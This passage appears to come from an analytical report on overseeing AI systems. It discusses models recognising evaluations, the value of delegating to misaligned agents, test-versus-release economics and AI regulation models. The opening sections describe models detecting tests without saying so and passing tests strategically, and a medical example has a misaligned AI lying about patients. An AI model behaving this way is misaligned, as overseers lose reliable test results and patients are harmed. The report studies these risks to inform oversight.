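Developers report similar behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Bergemann and colleagues summarise several. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5, the model often reasons explicitly about the purpose of evaluations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can distinguish evaluations from real use when asked to, but in more realistic tests it rarely says that it believes it is being tested. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that doesn't mention a test has failed to recognise it.

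*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time when it used the most informative layer. This shows that the information is present in the model, though not that it affects what the model does. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

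To judge whether screening would work, the principal needs to know what share of its tests the model can't distinguish from real tasks. The model's average accuracy at detecting tests is a poor guide to this. A model that identifies 80% of tests with certainty but can't distinguish the other 20% from real tasks would have high average accuracy, yet that 20% would be enough to screen it. A model that detected a faint but unmistakable sign in every test could not be screened.

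*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It measures how reliably a model recognises tests in general and how easily models recognise each benchmark, so an overseer could use it to find the most realistic benchmarks. The overseer would have to repeat the measurements for each new model, since larger models appear to be better at recognising tests.

### Whether to delegate at all

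A principal that can't test a system reliably may still have to decide whether to use it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* compares an agent's alignment with its accuracy (how good its information is) and its reach (which opportunities it can take up).

In one of the paper's examples, the principal can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Always opening it earns 2 on average. The agent knows one value that is not in the box. An aligned agent would use this knowledge to earn the principal 2.33. The agent in the example instead overvalues the contents by 4 or undervalues them by 3, with equal probability, and earns the principal only 1.92. Its better information is worth 0.33 and its misalignment costs 0.42, so the principal should decide for itself. (The paper's score for the agent omits two favourable cases, which exaggerates the gap but doesn't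 change the conclusion.)

In another example, the two parties have the same values and information, but the agent has access to two more boxes, both with good contents. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the principal earns 0.67 on average by itself and 1.90 through the agent. The agent could keep up to 1.23 each time without leaving the principal worse off. Greater reach can also do harm by giving the agent access to worse options. Permissions partly determine a system's reach, so the restrictions a principal chooses affect whether delegation is worthwhile.

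The paper distinguishes delegating a particular kind of decision from delegating every decision. A misaligned agent may be good enough for a particular kind of decision. To delegate everything, the principal would have to agree with the agent's preferences between any two actions once it knew the agent's beliefs and values. This is a reason to grant permissions by type of task, since a good record on one type shows that delegation is worthwhile there but may not carry over to others.

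### What to let the system know

To use this method, the principal needs probabilities for how the agent will behave and which decisions will arise. Fudenberg and Liang require less, since they consider only the best and worst that could happen. They limit the harm by controlling what the AI knows about patients instead of what it may do.

Suppose 30% of patients need a treatment, and the principal gains 1 for each correct treatment and loses 1 for each unnecessary one. The principal knows the 30% figure from past data and rejects any advice that contradicts it. The principal gives the AI one extra fact about each patient, such as whether they have an unusual heart rhythm, without knowing how that fact relates to the need for treatment. If the fact singles out 10% of patients, the AI can persuade the principal to treat at most those 10%. The principal would treat the other 90% only if at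 least half of them needed treatment, which would contradict the 30% figure. The principal's payoff per patient is therefore between −0.10 and 0.10.

The AI has more room to mislead if 40% of patients need treatment. Suppose the extra fact singles out exactly the 40% who need it. An aligned AI will say so, and the principal earns 0.40. A misaligned AI can claim that nobody in this group needs treatment and that two thirds of the remaining 60% do. This claim is consistent with the overall rate of 40%, so the principal treats the wrong 60% and loses 0.60. If the fact singled out slightly less than 20% of patients, this lie would no longer be possible, and the payoff would lie between about −0.20 and 0.20.

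In this case, the principal should provide the more detailed fact if it thinks the probability of misalignment is below one third, the narrower one if the probability is between one third and one half, and nothing if it is higher. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI is either fully aligned with the principal or completely opposed to it.

These limits protect the principal without any evidence about the AI, but evidence can change which limit is best. Suppose the principal puts the chance of misalignment at 40%, so it provides only the narrower fact. It then runs one test of the kind Chen and colleagues describe, which a misaligned system passes a quarter of the time. If the system passes, the chance of misalignment falls to about 14%, and the principal can provide the more detailed fact. But a misaligned system that recognised the test would pass every time, so a pass should leave the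 chance at 40%. A principal that overlooked this would provide the more detailed fact anyway, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.04 to 0.

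## Discounting future safety information in AI oversight

The overseer of an AI system usually has to decide what to permit before it has all the evidence. Some evidence takes months or years to arrive, and an impatient overseer gives it little weight. Impatience makes the principal too strict in Ali's model, but in AI oversight it can also make the overseer too lenient, because waiting for evidence often means postponing a profitable release.

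### Freedom and delay as experiments

Ali's principal learns about the agent by leaving it free, and an impatient principal ends this experiment too soon, which leads to over-binding. Impatience has the opposite effect on a developer with a finished AI system. The developer learns by delaying release to run more tests, but it earns nothing from the system until release. An impatient developer skips the extra tests and may release a system that it would have held back had it known more, which leads to under-binding.

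The developer also learns from the system after releasing it and may discover that the release was a mistake, just as Ali's principal eventually finds out that it has trusted a bad agent. This helps only if the developer can still withdraw the system before it does serious harm.

### Testing before a release

Suppose a release is worth 100 to the developer if the system is safe and costs it 500 if not, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 2%. If the developer releases the system now, it expects to earn

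0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 88

A perfect test takes one period, after which the developer releases the system only if it is safe. The expected value of testing is therefore 0.98 × 100 × δ, or 98δ. Testing is worthwhile if δ is above 88 ÷ 98, or about 0.90.

If the test catches only half of unsafe systems, there is a 1% chance that the system is unsafe and passes, which lowers the expected payoff from testing to 93δ. The developer may also bear only part of the harm. If it bears a tenth, it loses 50 from an unsafe release, and its expected payoff from releasing without a test is 97.

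| | Release now | Test first | Testing is worthwhile if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, developer bears all the harm | 88 | 98δ | 0.90 |
| Test catches half of unsafe systems, developer bears all the harm | 88 | 93δ | 0.95 |
| Perfect test, developer bears a tenth of the harm | 97 | 98δ | 0.99 |
| Test catches half of unsafe systems, developer bears a tenth of the harm | 97 | 97.5δ | 0.995 |

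Whether a developer meets these thresholds depends on how long the test takes. A developer that values a payoff a year away at 90% of the same payoff today has a δ of 0.90 for a year-long test and 0.991 for a month-long one. It would run the month-long test in the first three cases, but the year-long test only in the first, where it barely meets the threshold.

The example so far assumes that harm occurs as soon as the developer releases the system. If the harm comes later, the developer discounts it too. At δ = 0.92, a perfect test is worth 90 to a developer that bears all the harm, slightly more than the 88 from an immediate release. But if the harm would come ten periods after release, the developer discounts it to 43% of its full size. An immediate release is then worth 94, and the developer no longer runs the test. It would need a δ of about 0.94 to run it.

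### Harm that falls on others or cannot be undone

With a perfect test and immediate harm, the lowest δ at which testing is worthwhile depends on H, the harm that the developer takes into account:

minimum δ = 1 − H ÷ 4,900

A regulator that counts the full harm of 500 wants the test whenever the discount factor δ is above 0.90, while a developer that bears a tenth of that harm wants it only when δ is above 0.99. If both have a δ of 0.95, the regulator wants the test and the developer does not, even though they are equally patient.

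If the developer can withdraw an unsafe system quickly, the harm may be much smaller. At a harm of 20, testing is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.996, because releasing the system is then a low-harm way to find out whether it is safe. At a harm of 4,900 or more, testing is worthwhile for any developer that gives the future any weight.

That last result holds only if the developer counts the whole harm. A company that would go bankrupt after losing 1,000 has no financial reason to treat a harm of 100,000 as worse than one of 1,000, and it skips the test if its δ is below about 0.80. A company's own losses therefore least accurately reflect the harms that matter most to everyone else.

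Counting other people's gains can favour an earlier release. If a safe system also brings its users benefits worth 300, an immediate release is worth 382 to society and a perfect test is worth 392δ. Society should then wait only if δ is above about 0.97. Most systems in this example are safe, so the test usually delays something useful.

### How long safety information stays useful

An overseer can lose the benefit of a finding because the system it describes has gone out of use. The *effective discount factor* allows for this:

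effective discount factor = δ × chance that the information is still useful one period later

Suppose an overseer's discount factor δ is 0.99 per month and the developer replaces its model every six months on average, so the chance of replacement in any month is one in six. If nothing learned about the old model applies to the new one, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 5/6, or about 0.83. If a finding has an even chance of applying to the successor, the factor is about 0.91.

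| Chance that a finding applies to the successor | Effective discount factor per month | Value today of a finding that brings 1 a month from next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 37 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 99 |

A patient overseer may therefore behave like an impatient one. If its findings have a 50% chance of surviving each replacement, it would give up on an agent about as readily as a principal with a δ of 0.9. In the running example, such a principal permanently binds about six times as many good agents as one with a δ of 0.99.

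What an overseer learns about one model is more useful for overseeing later models if it concerns the causes of the model's behaviour, which are more likely to persist than the behaviour itself. For example, a fault in the training data may reappear in every model trained on that data, whereas an odd response to a particular phrasing may disappear at the next update. An overseer can therefore raise its effective discount factor by studying causes.

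A short product life also makes delay more expensive. Suppose the developer will retire the model on a fixed date six months from now and would earn its revenue evenly until then. A month's test now eliminates a sixth of the revenue instead of only postponing it, so the expected payoff is 82, compared with 88 from an immediate release. Even a developer that did not discount the future would refuse the test, and would accept a delay of at most about 19 days.

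Anthropic's (2026) account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example of safety information going out of date. The company's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. At the replacement rate assumed above, a model has only a 19% chance of still being in use after a nine-month study.

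Anthropic says it took a precautionary approach in these cases, applying the stricter safeguards before it had a clear answer. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. This is a form of partial binding, which gives a developer an option between releasing a system freely and holding it back while the evidence is still uncertain.

### Fast tests and slow evidence

Discounting hardly matters for tests that an overseer can run in minutes. An overseer that runs 1,000 tests a day and values a payoff a year away at 90% of the same payoff today has a discount factor δ of about 0.9999997 from one test to the next. If the developer also replaces the model every six months on average, and no information carries over to the new model, the effective δ is still about 0.99999.

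The crude plan behind Ali's theorem on perfect patience, which required 20,200 trials in the bank example, would take this overseer about 20 days. Those days carry only 0.6% of the total weight in its payoff. If an overseer skips such tests, discounting is therefore probably not the reason. It may think the tests reveal little, for example because the system can recognise them.

Impatience matters when more computing power can't produce the evidence any sooner. Some harms develop slowly or appear only when many people use a technology. A guest column in Business & Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley Jr., who invented Freon, a refrigerant, and a petrol additive that stopped engines knocking. The additive caused lead poisoning, and Freon released gases that damaged the ozone layer. Both products worked as intended, and governments eventually banned them. Repeating engine tests would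 not have measured the effect on people who breathed the exhaust for years.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, after which the new technology does more harm than good, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back.

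Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen. In a numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is to let sectors adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

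If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong, so faster progress increases the harm from being unable to switch back. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delaying adoption of a technology allows time to learn whether it is safe, and a higher discount rate shortens the delay. They use a rate of 4% a year. With 8% in their formula, the first sectors adopt the technology after about 9 years rather than 18, and full adoption takes about 26 years rather than about 40.

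Private firms also move too fast if they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, each firm bears the square root of the damage it causes, so it counts a harm of 4 as 2. Full adoption then comes after about 30 years. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the regulator sets a separate rate for each sector. A single rate for all sectors slows adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. That order is wrong if the sectors that could do the most harm to society are those where firms expect to lose the least. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a longer record of safety.

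The periods in this example are decades long because of the numbers chosen, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the true values well. The argument for waiting also relies on evidence arriving at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a regulator who chooses how widely people may use an AI technology in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that the regulator allows, from zero with no use to 100% with full use.

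Suppose full use is worth 100 per period if the technology is harmless and costs 500 if it is harmful. A regulator that could learn nothing would allow it if the chance of harm was below about 17%. If the regulator can learn from use and withdraw the technology afterwards, it should allow full use up to a chance of

(1 + δ) × 100 ÷ (600 + 100δ)

which is about 28% at δ = 0.9. (Gans's manuscript misprints two formulas, so the figures here follow from the payoffs it states.) Like Ali's principal, this regulator is stricter the less it cares about the future.

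If the regulator cannot reverse adoption, the best policy may be a limited release. At δ = 0.9 and an 18% chance of harm, allowing full use immediately has an expected payoff of −15, and never allowing it has a payoff of 0. Starting at about 45% of full use and expanding only if no harm appears has an expected payoff of about 9. At a 12% chance of harm, a regulator that could learn nothing would allow full use immediately, but one that can learn from a limited release does better to start at about 76%.

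Gans compares these results with learning in a laboratory, which reveals harm at the same rate however many people use the technology. In his table, an optimistic regulator is one that would allow adoption without further information.

| How the chance to learn changes first-period use | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | More use | Less if the regulator is optimistic, more if it is moderately pessimistic |
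| Learning in a laboratory | No change | Less if the regulator is optimistic, no change if it is pessimistic |

Gans argues that laboratory tests work best when a product behaves the same way after release. They are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A trial might show that a chatbot makes school assessment harder but miss the new ways of learning that develop around it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and have wider effects later.

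Gans also argues that caution has drawbacks. Several studies have found that AI makes workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience. The prospect of regulation can also discourage innovation. He cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that legal liability would be extended. When evidence comes only from use, a delay postpones the discovery of harm as well as the benefits.

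This argument is strongest for harms that a regulator can notice early and reverse. Gans mainly discusses job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and largely leaves aside catastrophic risks. Releasing a system to learn whether it is harmful is a poor approach when the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.

His assumption that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use also makes small trials look less useful than they often are. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 50,000 users has a 99% chance of revealing it, even if the product will eventually have 100 million. The assumption is more realistic for harms that appear only at scale, such as a gradual loss of trust in photographs.

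### A limit for a developer that knows more

Both models assume that the regulator sees the same evidence as everyone else. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops this assumption. The agent is now the developer, who learns privately about the technology's harms and benefits while developing it further, and nobody can reverse the development. The regulator is the principal and does not know what kind of information the developer will receive or how quickly, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed payoff, whatever the developer learns.

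One such rule charges a fixed fee for taking part and sets a hard limit on how far development may go. Because the fee is fixed, it doesn't affect when the developer chooses to stop. If the developer wants to stop early after bad news, the regulator would want it to stop too, because the developer always prefers at least as much development as the regulator does.

The hard limit applies when the evidence is favourable but not enough to justify the level the developer would choose. Suppose developing a beneficial technology to level l is worth l to each party. If the technology is harmful, the regulator loses l² and the developer loses a tenth of that. With a 90% chance that the technology is beneficial, the developer would like to stop at level 45 and the regulator at 4.5. The best rule sets a limit of about 8.2 and a fee of about 6.7. The limit is above 4.5 because the regulator collects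 the developer's expected gain through the fee.

If the developer learned enough to raise the chance to 93%, it would want to continue to level 66, while a regulator with the same information would want to stop at 6.6. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that it is the greatest danger for a regulator without a hard limit. In the worst case, the harm from a technology might become apparent at any time, and each stage without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to continue. For some payoffs, the regulator's possible loss then grows without bound as the highest feasible level of development rises.

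The limit can also stop development that both parties would want to continue. If the regulator knew that the developer had become 99% sure of a benefit, it would want development to reach level 49.5. But it cannot rely on the developer's word, because a less confident developer would make the same claim. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit only in response to its own evidence. In the example, if that evidence raised the chance of a benefit to 95% and the regulator expected to learn nothing more, it would raise the limit to about 17.

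Koh and Sanguanmoo's basic model has no discounting, so it doesn't directly cover impatience. However, a fixed fee and a hard limit are still the best rule when the regulator is unsure of the developer's payoffs, provided the developer wants at least as much development as the regulator. That would cover many developers that give too little weight to later harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that making developers pay for harm afterwards helps, but doesn't remove the conflict if there is a limit on how much a developer can be made to pay.

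### Competition between developers

A patient developer that bears all the harm may still skip a test because of its competitors. Suppose two developers each have a system like the one in the release example and a δ of 0.99. If one releases immediately while the other tests, the first gains customers worth 20 and the second loses a fifth of its release's value.

| One developer's expected payoff | The other tests first | The other releases now |
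|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 97 | 78 |
| Releases now | 108 | 88 |

Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and earn 88, although both would earn 97 if they tested. More patience would not help, since each would prefer to release even at δ = 1. They need an agreement that each can check, or a regulator that requires both to test.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. In the same article, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves]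 to the mast", which is what Ulysses does in the lines that Strotz quotes.

The later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

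Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

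In the example with two developers, a developer that promises to test regardless of what its competitor does earns 78 if the competitor releases immediately. If each instead promises to test as long as the other does, and both can check, each can earn 97. Without a reliable way to check, neither has to keep its promise.

Anthropic's own account also gives some evidence for acting first. Within months of Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and governments later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. A one-sided commitment can therefore change what competitors do, an effect the payoff table leaves out. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a dangerous level of capability would persuade others to act, but it reports less success there because the evidence was too ambiguous and governments moved slowly.

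Dropping a commitment also damages trust. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments. If competitors also dismiss these commitments, conditional promises will be harder to make too, because each depends on the other developers believing it.

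### Inferring a developer's patience

One decision to release a system or hold it back is weak evidence of how much a developer discounts the future. At a δ of 0.99, the developer in the release example would run a perfect test, but it would skip the test if it thought the chance of harm was 0.1% instead of 2%, if it bore only a twentieth of the harm, or if a competitor would take a tenth of its business during the delay.

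A developer's decision to wait doesn't reveal its discount factor, δ, either. A developer with a δ of only 0.5 would still run the test if an unsafe release would cost it 2,500. A developer might wait because it is patient, because it fears a lawsuit, or because it has just found evidence of a serious fault.

An outsider could learn more by watching how a developer responds to delays of different lengths, but it would still be hard to separate impatience from competition and short product lives, because a longer delay also gives competitors more time and brings the model's replacement closer. Comparing decisions made under different pressures would help, such as one developer's choices about a product with close competitors and a product with none. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge does not allow such a comparison, and a patient company that expected its competitors to carry on could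 have made the same choice.
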